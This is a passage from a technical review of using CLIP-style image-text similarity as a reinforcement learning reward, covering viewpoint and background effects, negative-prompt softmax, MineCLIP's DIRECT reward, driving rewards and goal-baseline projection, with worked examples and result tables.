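Rocamonde and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that appearance matters. Their MountainCar agents learned only with realistic textures. The goal prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". With those textures and a projection that uses a baseline prompt, the reward varied smoothly with the car's position, and at stronger settings of the projection the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill. The researchers suspect that realistic pictures work better because they are closer to the photos CLIP learned from.

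They then varied the appearance of the humanoid on the kneeling task:

| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed, angled slightly down | 100% |

The researchers replaced the original camera, which moved with the robot, partly because it made some of their tasks impossible to judge. They did not test the new camera with the old textures, so the last 9 points may understate the effect of changing only the camera. Only one researcher labelled the videos, but a jump from 36% to 91% with the same prompt and task is hard to explain by labelling.

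The new colours evidently changed how strongly the embedding responds to position and pose, even though they were the same in every frame. If the three parts were independent, the colours would have gone into c and changed only the constant. The default humanoid may look too unlike anything in CLIP's training data for the embedding to reflect its bent knees. The shared part of the scene can't reorder states directly, but it affects how large p·g is compared with v·g.

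### Objects count for more than poses

CLIP pays more attention to which objects are in a picture than to what state they are in. Schrodi and colleagues measured this object bias in 98 models of the CLIP type with the formula

bias = ½ (similarity of images sharing an object − similarity of images with different objects) − ½ (the same difference for attributes)

where attributes are properties such as colour or material. Most of the models had a positive value, meaning that objects influence the embedding more. Models with very large training sets were less biased.

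CLIP is biased towards objects over attributes because captions are more likely to mention a visible object than a visible attribute. This is true even though attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images. Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on images of digits, choosing for each model a different feature, such as colour or thickness, that every caption had to mention. Each model became biased towards its chosen feature. The bias was stronger in image encoders than in text encoders, because an image encoder has to predict what the caption will mention.

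This is awkward for a reward because the robot, the most reliably captioned thing in "a humanoid robot kneeling", is in every frame, so its contribution to the score is mostly constant. The word that distinguishes success from failure describes a pose. Two of the humanoid's other tasks show this difficulty: agents succeeded 64% of the time at putting their hands on their hips and never at crossing their arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell these poses from ordinary standing. Reducing object bias may not solve the problem, though. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias and its accuracy on attributes, and models that were better at objects tended to be better at attributes too.

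Other objects in view also affect the score. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, computed an average CLIP embedding for each object in a set of synthetic two-object scenes. Adding the averages for the two objects in each scene explained 75% of the variation between the scenes' embeddings, or 84% when they also accounted for position. So if a chair comes into view, it adds roughly the same amount to the score whether or not the robot is kneeling.

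An object's position in the frame and its size also affect the score. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a picture of a table and a dog in which "dog" dropped out of the embedding's main concepts once the dog moved from the centre to the edge. In one of the robot tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the robot inserts a peg about 7 pixels wide into a hole. ViT-B/32 cuts the image into 32-by-32-pixel squares, so the peg's whole width fits inside one square and the score hardly responds to the insertion.

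### Measurements of background and viewpoint effects

Newer experiments show that viewpoint can change a reward drastically. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, tested SigLIP2, a later relative of CLIP, on expert runs of three simulated robot-arm tasks. They measured whether the score rose over the course of each run, on a scale where 100 means a steady rise and −100 a steady fall. Three cameras gave these averages:

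| Task | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | −72.8 | −19.5 | −11.5 |
| Open a drawer | −56.8 | −29.9 | 19.7 |
| Open a door | −14.8 | 7.8 | 29.5 |

For the drawer and the door, progress tended to raise the reward from some cameras and lower it from others. Results also varied a lot from run to run. But random noise would pull these figures towards 0, so the −73 from the first camera must mean that SigLIP2 was misjudging the button task itself. Camera angle mattered much less in another test, where the model had to pick the better of two moments from clumsy or random runs. For the button, it was right about 45% of the time from every camera, slightly worse than guessing.

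Backgrounds also have large but uneven effects. For *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) edited photos from 33 ImageNet categories to place each object in 20 different settings. The accuracy of the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP fell by 24 percentage points on average, with almost no loss for some categories and more than 50 points for others. When they altered the edited images further, the accuracy of ViT-bigG, the type of model that succeeded at kneeling, fell from 61.6% to 34.2% when the viewpoint changed and to 33.5% when the object's size changed. Shifting the object sideways or up and down made no real difference (62.2%), which suggests that the dog's disappearance had something to do with the table competing for attention. For a humanoid, walking away from the camera may well affect the reward more than moving across the picture.

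Embeddings can also identify a scene almost perfectly while containing little information about progress. In *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a simple classifier used embeddings from a pre-trained vision-language model to identify the scene with 99.6% accuracy and the stage of the task with 1.2%. The stage was hard to identify even from the robot's joint readings, which gave only 25.6%. The embeddings came from a model other than CLIP that was the basis of a robot controller, but Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CLIP. When they plotted embeddings from five robot tasks filmed from three viewpoints, the points grouped by viewpoint and not by task. The raw reward swung sharply when they switched cameras every five steps during a successful run.

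A model trained specifically to give rewards can still score the same run differently when a different camera films it. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) tested two such models. Switching to a second camera changed ReWiND's rewards by 18.5% and those of DiTaR, the paper's own model, by 3.2%.

Accuracy, ordering and clustering are all indirect measures of f. In a simulator, an experimenter can measure f directly by rendering each pose under many combinations of light, camera and background, then comparing the score's variance within poses to its total variance. The result applies only to the prompt and range of conditions tested.

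### Deciding what is irrelevant

A single raw score can't be separated into its parts. A score of 0.268 could reflect a better pose or a brighter lamp, so any correction needs further information. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images of robot scenes from several camera angles, with labels showing which images depicted the same scene. The fine-tuning treated any difference between two views of the same scene as irrelevant. This addresses camera angle, but it doesn't train the model to ignore lighting.

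Which image features are irrelevant also depends on the goal. With the prompt "a room with the lamp on", the reward should depend on brightness and ignore the robot's pose. So for each repair, we need to ask which features it treats as irrelevant and what information determines that choice.

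## Comparing the goal prompt with negative or baseline prompts

The bright light in frame D raises its score on all three prompts, including "a humanoid robot kneeling". A reward that measures how far the goal prompt's score exceeds the other prompts' scores is unaffected by any increase they all share. However, someone has to choose the other prompts, and the reward can be badly wrong in situations that none of them describes.

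### The softmax probability of the goal

The most common comparison uses the same softmax as CLIP's training. Take N prompts with embeddings t₁ to t_N, one of which is the goal prompt g. The reward is the probability

P = exp(s·g/τ) / [exp(s·t₁/τ) + … + exp(s·t_N/τ)]

where τ is the temperature. (Baumli and colleagues compute this probability too, before turning it into success or failure with a threshold.) If a lamp adds the same amount k to every score, every exponential grows by the factor exp(k/τ), and the factor cancels. With only the goal and baseline prompts, the formula reduces to

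P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s·g − s·b)/τ))

which depends on the frame only through the prompt contrast, s·g − s·b.

At τ = 0.01, the value that CLIP's own training settles on, the four frames get these rewards:

| Frame | Raw score | P with g and b | P with g, b and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (standing) | 0.240 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B (half-crouched) | 0.252 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| C (kneeling) | 0.275 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
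| D (lying, bright light) | 0.268 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Frame B now ranks above D. The EPIC distance from the success labels falls from 0.40 for the raw score to 0.14 with two prompts and 0.08 with three. If the bright light adds 0.021 to every score, switching it off does not change either of D's probabilities.

The cancellation is only approximate when an effect multiplies both scores by the same factor instead of adding the same amount to each. For example, background clutter that lowers the kneeling robot's raw score from 0.275 to 0.263 in this way lowers its two-prompt probability only from 0.79 to 0.78.

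Effects that differ between the prompts don't cancel. If v is the part of the frame embedding that varies with lighting and scenery, the contrast still contains v·(g − b). If the bright light raised the goal score by 0.006 more than the baseline score, frame D would get 0.31 instead of 0.20, matching the half-crouch. Similar prompts limit this problem, because v·(g − b) can't exceed the length of v times the length of g − b. The length of g − b is 0.45 for the example's goal and baseline prompts, which have a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for two captions of unrelated photos with a cosine of about 0.51.

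### Temperature and saturation

Here are the two-prompt rewards again at three temperatures:

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 1.0000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

At high temperatures, P is close to ½ + (s·g − s·b)/(4τ), which is linear in the difference between the two similarities. The rewards bunch together again, now near ½, but the lamp's effect still cancels. Comparing prompts produces the cancellation and the temperature controls the spread, so the two can be adjusted separately.

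At low temperatures the reward saturates. Moving from standing to half-crouched raises the reward by 0.21 at τ = 0.01 but by only 0.0003 at τ = 0.001, so at the lower temperature an agent that starts upright gets almost no signal that bending its knees helps. The slope of P with respect to the contrast is P(1 − P)/τ, which is largest at P = ½ and nearly zero when P is close to 0 or 1. Low temperatures also magnify errors in the contrast. An error of 0.005 multiplies the odds of the goal prompt by 1.6 at τ = 0.01 and by about 150 at τ = 0.001.

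Using the logarithm of P as the reward, instead of P itself, avoids the flat region far from the goal. At τ = 0.01, frames A to D get rewards of −2.30, −1.17, −0.24 and −1.62. Even at τ = 0.001, going from standing to half-crouched raises the reward by 14. But every reward is now negative, which brings back termination bias.

CLIP's learned temperature is a convenient default. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) keeps it when training CLIP further as a reward model. However, CLIP learned that value while picking one caption out of 32,768, most of them about something unrelated. Reward prompts often differ by a single word, and their scores are much closer together. It is safer to collect frames from an untrained agent and from a few successes, measure how much the contrast varies among them, and set the temperature to about that amount.

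### MineCLIP's DIRECT reward

The best-known reward of this kind comes from Minecraft. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, trained a version of CLIP on 640,000 pairs of short gameplay clips and the narration that went with them. The result, MineCLIP, compares a sentence with the last 16 frames of what the agent sees. For the goal "shear a sheep", the negative prompts may include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The reward, which they named DIRECT, is

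r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

A random guess would give the goal a probability of 1/N, so the agent earns a reward only when MineCLIP matches its behaviour to the goal with a probability above 1/N.

Fan and colleagues compared DIRECT with two alternatives on four animal tasks. One uses P itself as the reward. The other, DELTA, uses the change in P since the previous step and was designed for tasks with stationary targets. A single agent learned all four tasks in a world with cows, sheep and pigs, and also received a bonus for each success. The table gives success rates in percent, with the spread between training runs. The last column shows agents with a hand-written reward that had access to the animals' positions in the simulator.

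| Task | DIRECT | P alone | DELTA | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 | 62.8 ± 40.1 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 | 52.3 ± 33.2 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 |

Each figure is an average of only three training runs, with 200 test episodes per run. The spread for milking is so wide that it could come from two runs near 91% and one near 12%. The cow-hunting result is much more reliable, and its jump from 0% to 83.5% is unlikely to be luck.

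A good reward formula isn't enough if the encoder can't recognise the scene. When Fan and colleagues took the reward from OpenAI's original CLIP, their Minecraft agents never succeeded at any of the eight tasks whose success the simulator can check. Agents rewarded only for success completed one of these tasks, fighting a spider, 47.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that CLIP did poorly because Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones.

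### Why subtracting chance made such a difference

Fan and colleagues justify the clipping by saying that probabilities below chance are highly uncertain. They don't explain why the effect on success was so large, and they didn't test subtraction and clipping separately. The size of the effect has at least three plausible explanations.

The most obvious problem is that P rewards the agent even when it does nothing in particular. With four equally likely prompts, P is 0.25 on every step. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, receiving 0.25 forever gives a discounted return of 25. A success bonus of 1 would be small compared with that, but the hand-written reward's bonus of 200 would not.

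The kneeling example shows the same thing. If kneeling ends the episode, staying half-crouched forever is worth 0.31/0.01 = 31, which is 39 times the single reward of 0.79 for kneeling. With DIRECT and two prompts, kneeling earns 0.29 and the other three frames earn 0, so staying half-crouched is worth nothing. Subtraction without clipping would instead create termination bias, because standing would earn −0.40 per step. In the sheep-hunting task, killing any animal also ends the episode.

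Another explanation is the learning algorithm, which stored good episodes and trained the agent to imitate them. An unsuccessful episode was stored if its return was at least two standard deviations above the average of those already stored. Suppose an agent wanders for 500 steps at P = 0.25, which totals 125. In another episode, it chases the right sheep for 20 steps at P = 0.8, spends 80 steps at 0.25, and then kills a pig by mistake, which totals 36. The wandering episode would be more likely to be stored. Under DIRECT, the wandering episode totals 0 and the chase episode totals 11.

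Clipping also removes much of the noise early in training. Fan and colleagues noticed that untrained agents swing the camera so abruptly that the video no longer resembles human gameplay, and the quality of the reward drops. If P fluctuates around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05 during this period, an agent rewarded with P receives an average of 0.25 per step, while one rewarded with DIRECT receives 0.02.

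Clipping works here only because the subtraction comes first. *ReCAST* also clips its raw CLIP scores at 0, but this has no effect because the lowest score among all its trained models is 0.26.

The drawback is that DIRECT ignores progress below chance. In the two-prompt example, standing and half-crouching both get a reward of 0. This may partly explain why the hand-written reward, which is given for every step closer to the animal, did so much better with sheep. *RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) notes that milking and shearing are hard to learn from success alone because the target is small. But the sheep results also depend on how the agent is trained. When Fan and colleagues trained one new agent on 12 tasks by imitating successful episodes from earlier training, its success at shearing rose to 73.5%, while cow hunting fell to 46.8%.

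### Choosing the negative prompts

A negative prompt has no effect unless its similarity scores are close to the goal prompt's. Suppose the only negative for the kneeling task is "a bowl of fruit", which scores about 0.15 on every frame. Then P is 0.9999 for standing and 0.999996 for kneeling, a difference too small for the agent to learn from.

Unrelated sentences also distort the chance level, 1/N, that DIRECT subtracts from P. Adding ten of them to the goal and baseline prompts barely changes P, but 1/N falls from 0.5 to 0.083. The half-crouched robot then earns 0.23 per step instead of 0, so the reward again encourages hovering. The subtraction makes sense only if all N prompts plausibly describe what the agent might be doing. Fan and colleagues' negatives meet this condition because each names something the agent could do to an animal in front of it.

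Negative prompts work better when they describe a near miss, but they shouldn't paraphrase the goal. Adding "a humanoid robot standing" as a negative lowers the reward for standing from 0.10 to 0.03 and the reward for kneeling only from 0.79 to 0.75. If a paraphrase such as "a robot on its knees" were added instead and also scored 0.275 on frame C, it would cut the two-prompt reward for kneeling from 0.79 to 0.44. Paraphrases should be treated as goal prompts, with their probabilities added to P.

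A negative prompt should describe a state where the agent might get stuck, because a prompt for a stage it has to pass through can also do harm. Suppose that "a humanoid robot crouching" scores 0.245 on frame A and 0.275 on frame B. Adding it to the goal and baseline prompts gives a reward of 0.086 for standing and 0.076 for half-crouching, so the reward falls when the agent takes its first step towards kneeling.

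The number of negatives matters as well. If the goal leads each of N − 1 rivals by a margin d, then

P = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−d/τ))

With d = 0.013 and τ = 0.01, P is 0.79 with one rival, 0.27 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. To keep P the same, the lead has to grow by τ ln(N − 1), which for ten rivals is 0.023, more than the contrast usually varies in the example. A few well-chosen negatives are therefore better than a long list, unless the temperature is also lower.

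An experimenter could also draw new negatives at random at every step. The reward for the same frame would then vary. For example, kneeling gets 0.79 against the baseline prompt alone and 0.94 against the standing prompt alone. The average reward would still depend only on the frame, so the best policy would still be well defined, but the agent would need more samples to find it. Random negatives would also make it harder for the agent to exploit a quirk of any one negative. Fixed negatives seem the better starting point because these rewards are already noisy, but this is a judgement from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

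### Frames that match none of the prompts

The probabilities always add up to 1, even when no prompt describes the image. Suppose the robot walks out of view, leaving an empty floor that scores 0.150 on the goal prompt, 0.145 on the baseline prompt and 0.140 on the standing prompt. All three scores are very low, but the goal prompt's small lead gives it a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.17 for the half-crouched robot. DIRECT doesn't help, because 0.51 is well above chance.

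The agent can't exploit the raw score this way, because an empty floor scores far below any frame with a robot in it. One remedy is to add a prompt such as "an empty room", but that covers only the cases someone has thought of. Another is to check separately whether any prompt fits the frame.

### Positive and negative prompts in driving

Driving researchers have mostly used plain differences instead of a softmax. They started with the negative prompt alone. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, argue that "drive safely" is a poor goal prompt because safe driving can look like almost anything, whereas a collision has a recognisable appearance. Their reward is

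r = 1 − s·n

where n is the embedding of "White car collides with a blue car." They tested it in a simple highway simulator, after replacing its coloured rectangles with realistic pictures of cars. An episode counted as a success if the car survived for more than 30 steps without a collision. These are the successes in 17 test episodes with image-based rewards:

| Reward | Training traffic | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
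|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − similarity to the collision prompt | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Similarity to "White car drives safely." | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| A constant for every step survived | 17 | 15 | 9 |

The collision prompt clearly beats the safety prompt, but a constant reward, which contains no information about the scene, does almost as well as the collision prompt. The difference of two episodes between them in the densest traffic could easily be chance. If similarities are around 0.25, the collision reward is about 0.75 per step and the safety reward only 0.25. Both mainly reward survival, but errors in the similarity matter less against the larger constant. Adding 0.5 to the safety reward would show how much of its disadvantage comes from its lower value. The collision prompt did contribute something, since cars trained with it travelled 694 metres in the training traffic, compared with 610 for the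 constant reward. A version that scored 30-frame videos also did better in the densest traffic, with 14 successes.

A single negative prompt has no protection against the lamp, because anything that raises s·n lowers the reward. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, therefore paired it with a positive prompt:

R = α(s·g) − β(s·n), with α + β = 1

The goal prompt was "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the negative prompt was "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Both weights were 0.5, so R is half the difference between the two scores, and any increase shared by both cancels. With unequal weights, part of a shared increase would remain. For example, if α = 0.7 for the goal prompt and β = 0.3 for the negative prompt, a lamp that adds 0.021 to both scores would raise the reward by 0.0084.

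Next, they clipped R to the range from −0.03 to 0 and stretched that range to run from 0 to 1:

R′ = (clip(R, −0.03, 0) + 0.03) / 0.03

The bounds were chosen by experiment and don't transfer to other tasks. With the kneeling and standing prompts, frames A to D have R values of −0.015, −0.005, 0.0135 and −0.008. Rescaled with these bounds, they become 0.50, 0.83, 1 and 0.73, so a robot lying on the floor gets almost three-quarters of the maximum reward.

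R′ affects the reward indirectly by setting a target speed, equal to R′ times the maximum speed. The reward increases as the car's speed gets closer to that target. It is then multiplied by three terms, each between 0 and 1, that measure whether the car is in the middle of its lane, points along the road and holds a steady line. In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, agents trained with this reward completed 93% of test routes. Agents trained with LORD's reward completed none and averaged 0.17 km/h, since a parked car rarely collides. Adding a speed reward to LORD raised its completion rate to 67%.

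Those comparisons mix the effect of the prompts with that of the other terms. An ablation gives cleaner evidence:

| Prompts | Success rate | Average collision speed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 75% | 1.47 km/h |
| Negative only | 77% | 0.94 km/h |
| Both | 93% | 0.02 km/h |

The ablation result depends on how the researchers scaled the single-prompt versions. Half of a typical CLIP score is well above 0, so if they kept the bounds of the paired version, the positive-only reward would be 1 on every frame, and the ablation would compare the paired reward with a constant.

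Huang, Sheng and colleagues also looked at the scores during individual accidents. In a side collision, the positive score did not drop, but the negative score rose sharply, so the contrast correctly fell. When the car left the road, both scores fell and the contrast stayed roughly flat. Neither prompt mentions leaving the road, so this is an experimental example of the empty-floor problem. A contrast can separate two states with the same positive score, but it can also give equal rewards to states that the positive score alone would separate. This qualifies a theoretical argument in *DriveVLM-RL*, a later paper from the same group, that paired prompts always discriminate better than one.

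### Prompts that change with the scene

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the score of a "present" prompt, which describes the current hazard, from that of an "ideal" prompt. To cover dangers that fixed prompts might miss, a separate small vision-language model writes a new pair of prompts as the car drives, whenever a frame's embedding is far from every embedding in a store of recent ones.

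Agents trained with rewritten prompts completed 97% of test routes in CARLA, against 93% for VLM-RL, but the difference is within the spread between training runs. Removing the prompt contrast lowered the success rate to 67%. Removing the reward terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability lowered it to 0%, with an average speed of 0.58 km/h. The contrast evidently helps, but agents can't learn to drive from it alone. Because the ablation removed the contrast entirely, it doesn't test whether rewriting the prompts is better than keeping them fixed. A drawback of rewriting is that the reward can jump when the prompts change, even if the car is driving the same way.

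*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) keeps VLM-RL's fixed pair of prompts and adds a second contrast only when an object detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal. A larger model then processes several recent frames and generates a negative prompt such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The method adds the two contrasts, clips the sum to the range from −0.1 to 0.2 and rescales it as before. The paper describes the second contrast as a penalty, but the formula allows it to be positive. If the frame still matches the clear-road prompt better than the danger prompt, detecting a cyclist raises the reward.

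The researchers retrained the earlier methods in harder traffic, with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate at 57%, compared with 40% for VLM-RL and 0% for LORD. It collided at a much lower average speed than VLM-RL (1.75 vs. 10.09 km/h), but more often (0.20 vs. 0.10 collisions per episode).

A further experiment shows how closely the agents' caution follows the wording of the prompts. The researchers removed all collision penalties and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist:

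| Reward | Recent episodes with a vehicle collision | Total collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene (hand-written, no prompts) | 81% | 556 ± 11 |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 608 ± 35 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 476 ± 176 |

VLM-RL's negative prompt describes two cars colliding. Its agents were the best at avoiding other cars but the worst at avoiding other road users. The advantage of the rewritten prompts is less certain because results varied widely between runs. It also didn't lead to higher success in unfamiliar towns, where DriveVLM-RL completed 5.8% of routes on average, compared with 6.8% for VLM-RL and 14.3% for the hand-written reward.

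### Sigmoid-trained encoders

SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, scores each image-text pair on its own. Its training treats every pair as a yes-or-no question, and the resulting probability has the form

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s·g − m)/τ))

where training sets both the temperature τ and the midpoint m, the score at which P is ½. No other prompts appear in the formula, which seems to make negatives unnecessary.

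The sigmoid does solve the problem of the empty floor. With τ = 0.01 and m = 0.265, the floor's score of 0.150 becomes a probability of about 0.00001. But the formula is the two-prompt softmax with the baseline score replaced by a fixed number, so if a lamp raises s·g, its effect no longer cancels. With the same settings, the half-crouched robot gets 0.21 and the robot lying in bright light gets 0.57. For a fixed prompt, the sigmoid changes the spacing of the raw scores but not their order, so no choice of m or τ could have fixed SigLIP2's falling scores in Roy and colleagues' button-pressing task.

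The learned midpoint may also be unsuitable for a reward. Almost all pairs in a training batch are mismatches, so the model learns to assign a low probability unless the match is strong. An agent's frames may all receive probabilities near 0, where the sigmoid curve is flat.

The two formulas can be combined, with the sigmoid detecting whether the robot is in view and the softmax scoring its pose. The sigmoid should use the baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", because using the goal prompt there would bring back the lighting error. With m = 0.20 in the sigmoid, the four example frames keep more than 99% of their three-prompt rewards, while the reward for the empty floor drops from 0.51 to 0.002.

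## Projecting onto the direction from baseline to goal

The line from the embedding of the baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", to the embedding of the goal prompt, "a humanoid robot kneeling", represents the change the agent should make. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed goal-baseline regularisation, a reward that counts a frame's position along this line and gives less weight to its position in every other direction. It ranks frames B and D of the kneeling example correctly, but later tests on robot arms showed no consistent benefit.

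### The formula

The regularised reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here s, g and b are the unit-length embeddings of the frame, the goal prompt and the baseline prompt, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The projection proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. The strength α, between 0 and 1, sets how far s moves towards that line before the formula measures its distance from g.

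A little algebra turns this into a form that needs only dot products. Let d be the arrow of length 1 that points from b to g:

d = (g − b) / ‖g − b‖

The difference s − g has a part along d, of length d·s − d·g, and a part at right angles to d. Moving s towards the line leaves the first part alone and shrinks the second by the factor 1 − α. By Pythagoras, the squared distance in the formula is therefore

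(d·s − d·g)² + (1 − α)² × [‖s − g‖² − (d·s − d·g)²]

Because s and g have length 1, ‖s − g‖² equals 2(1 − s·g). Substituting this gives

R = 1 − (1 − α)²(1 − s·g) − ½(1 − (1 − α)²)(d·s − d·g)²

At α = 0 the last term disappears and R = s·g, the raw score. At α = 1 the middle term disappears and R depends only on the position along d.

The remaining quantities come from the similarities already in the example:

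- ‖g − b‖ = √(2(1 − g·b))
- d·s = (s·g − s·b) / ‖g − b‖
- d·g = (1 − g·b) / ‖g − b‖

The extra cost over the raw score is one dot product per frame.

### The example frames

With g·b = 0.90, the distance ‖g − b‖ is 0.447 and d·g is 0.224. For the kneeling frame, d·s = (0.275 − 0.262)/0.447 = 0.029, so at α = 1 its reward is 1 − ½(0.029 − 0.224)² = 0.981. The full results are:

| Frame | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
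|---|---|---|---|
| A (standing) | 0.240 | 0.782 | 0.963 |
| B (half-crouched) | 0.252 | 0.791 | 0.971 |
| C (kneeling) | 0.275 | 0.805 | 0.981 |
| D (lying, bright light) | 0.268 | 0.793 | 0.968 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| EPIC distance | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Full projection ranks the half-crouch (B) above the robot lying in bright light (D). At α = 0.5, D still scores slightly higher than B, but the EPIC distance improves a lot anyway. B and D are both labelled as failures, so swapping their rewards would not change the distance.

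The range of rewards gets narrower as their order improves. Full projection almost halves the range and raises all the rewards to nearly 1. They are this high because the projection places every frame on a line between two text embeddings, which removes the modality gap, and not because the frames match the goal well. On that line, the standing frame is 39% of the way from baseline to goal and the kneeling frame is 56%.

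The larger constant also means the critic has to be more accurate. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in its prediction for a standing robot is now about 120 times the gain from half-crouching for one step, compared with 20 times for the raw score. If all episodes have the same length, subtracting a constant (here about 0.97) and multiplying the result by about 50 again fixes this.

### Full projection and the two-prompt softmax

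Write c for the prompt contrast, s·g − s·b. At α = 1 the reward simplifies to

R = 1 − (1 − g·b − c)² / (4(1 − g·b))

For a fixed pair of prompts, only the contrast c in this formula changes from frame to frame. R rises with c as long as c < 1 − g·b, or equivalently d·s < d·g. Above that limit, a better match would lower the reward. In the example, the limit is 0.10 and the kneeling frame's c is 0.013. A frame could exceed the limit only if the two prompts were near-paraphrases.

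The two-prompt softmax also rises with c and depends on nothing else in the frame. Below the limit, the two rewards therefore rank any set of frames in the same order, and the lamp's effect cancels in both.

Full projection and the softmax can still rank trajectories differently, because returns sum rewards over steps. Suppose one robot spends three steps half-crouched, and another stands for two steps and kneels for one. Without discounting, full projection gives the first robot a return of 2.913 and the second 2.907. The softmax at τ = 0.01 gives them 0.93 and 0.99, so it ranks the second higher.

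The reason is the shape of the two curves. For small contrasts the projected reward is close to

R ≈ 1 − (1 − g·b)/4 + c/2

so it has a slope of about ½ everywhere that matters and never saturates in practice. At τ = 0.01 the softmax has a slope of 25 at its steepest point and flattens out on either side. Projection has no temperature to tune, but someone who wants a wider range has to rescale the reward separately.

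Before clipping, the driving reward in VLM-RL is half the difference between the scores for a positive and a negative prompt. By the same approximation, this reward and the full-projection reward differ by a nearly constant amount if the baseline prompt is used as the negative prompt.

### Why an intermediate strength can be better

Rearranging the general formula gives

R = (1 − α)² × (raw score) + (1 − (1 − α)²) × (fully projected reward)

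so partial projection is a weighted average of the two extremes. The weights are easy to misjudge. At α = 0.5 the raw score has a weight of only 25%, but it varies more than the projected reward and so still has a large influence. The raw score puts D ahead of B by 0.016, while the projected reward puts B ahead by only 0.003. The weight of the raw score has to fall below 17% before B wins, which takes an α of about 0.59.

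A lamp that adds 0.021 to both scores adds 0.021 × (1 − α)² to the reward. At α = 0.5 that is 0.005, a little over half of what the robot gains by going from standing to half-crouched. With the raw score, the lamp adds 1.75 times as much as the half-crouch does.

Keeping some of the raw score helps when the robot leaves the picture. The empty floor from the softmax example has a slightly positive contrast, so full projection gives it 0.977, more than the half-crouched robot. At α = 0.5 it gets 0.771, less than any frame with a robot in it, because its raw score is low. With these invented numbers, an α of 0.6 puts all five frames in the right order, from lowest to highest: empty floor, standing, lying, half-crouched, kneeling. Only values between about 0.59 and 0.62 do this, so an experimenter would be unlikely to guess one.

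Rocamonde and colleagues recommend intermediate values of α because nobody can be sure the direction from b to g contains everything relevant. They report that most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1. Choosing α doesn't require training any agents, because the dot products for a set of labelled frames are enough to compute the reward at every α. If the labels also record partial progress, and not only success, they can be used to check whether the reward ranks failures in the right order.

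### The original experiments

In CartPole, the goal prompt was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline was "pole and cart". The reward peaked at the upright position for every value of α, so there was little for projection to improve. In MountainCar, the baseline was "a car in the mountain". Projection mattered more there, and combining it with realistic textures produced the smooth reward curve. Agents reached 100% success in both tasks at most values of α. This suggests the method is robust, but it also means that success rates in these tasks can't show how much projection helps.

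The kneeling task provides better evidence. Rocamonde and colleagues computed the EPIC distance between the reward and human labels for four CLIP encoders of different sizes, at a range of projection strengths α. Projection reduced the distance for all four, and more for the small encoders than the large ones. This makes sense if small encoders let more irrelevant detail into the score. Agents trained with the smaller encoders never learned to kneel, and it is unknown whether projection could have changed that for any of them, because the published success rates don't compare different values of α.

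The paper's best-known results, in which a humanoid kneels, does the splits and sits in the lotus position, came from training without projection. They are evidence that the raw score works as a reward when the encoder is very large.

Projection also failed to help on the three humanoid tasks where agents had done badly without it: crossing the arms, putting the hands on the hips and standing on one leg. The researchers trained agents at α = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a person judged videos of them. Results at 0.2 looked about the same as at 0, and higher values made them worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that projection may be more useful for small encoders, or that the improvement in the reward was too small to affect the agents.

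Neither suggestion explains why performance fell. Higher values of α shrink the differences in reward between poses and add a larger constant, which may have hurt training, or the direction may have been a poor one for these tasks. Repeating the runs with the rewards rescaled to the same average and spread at every α would distinguish between these explanations.

### Independent tests on robot arms

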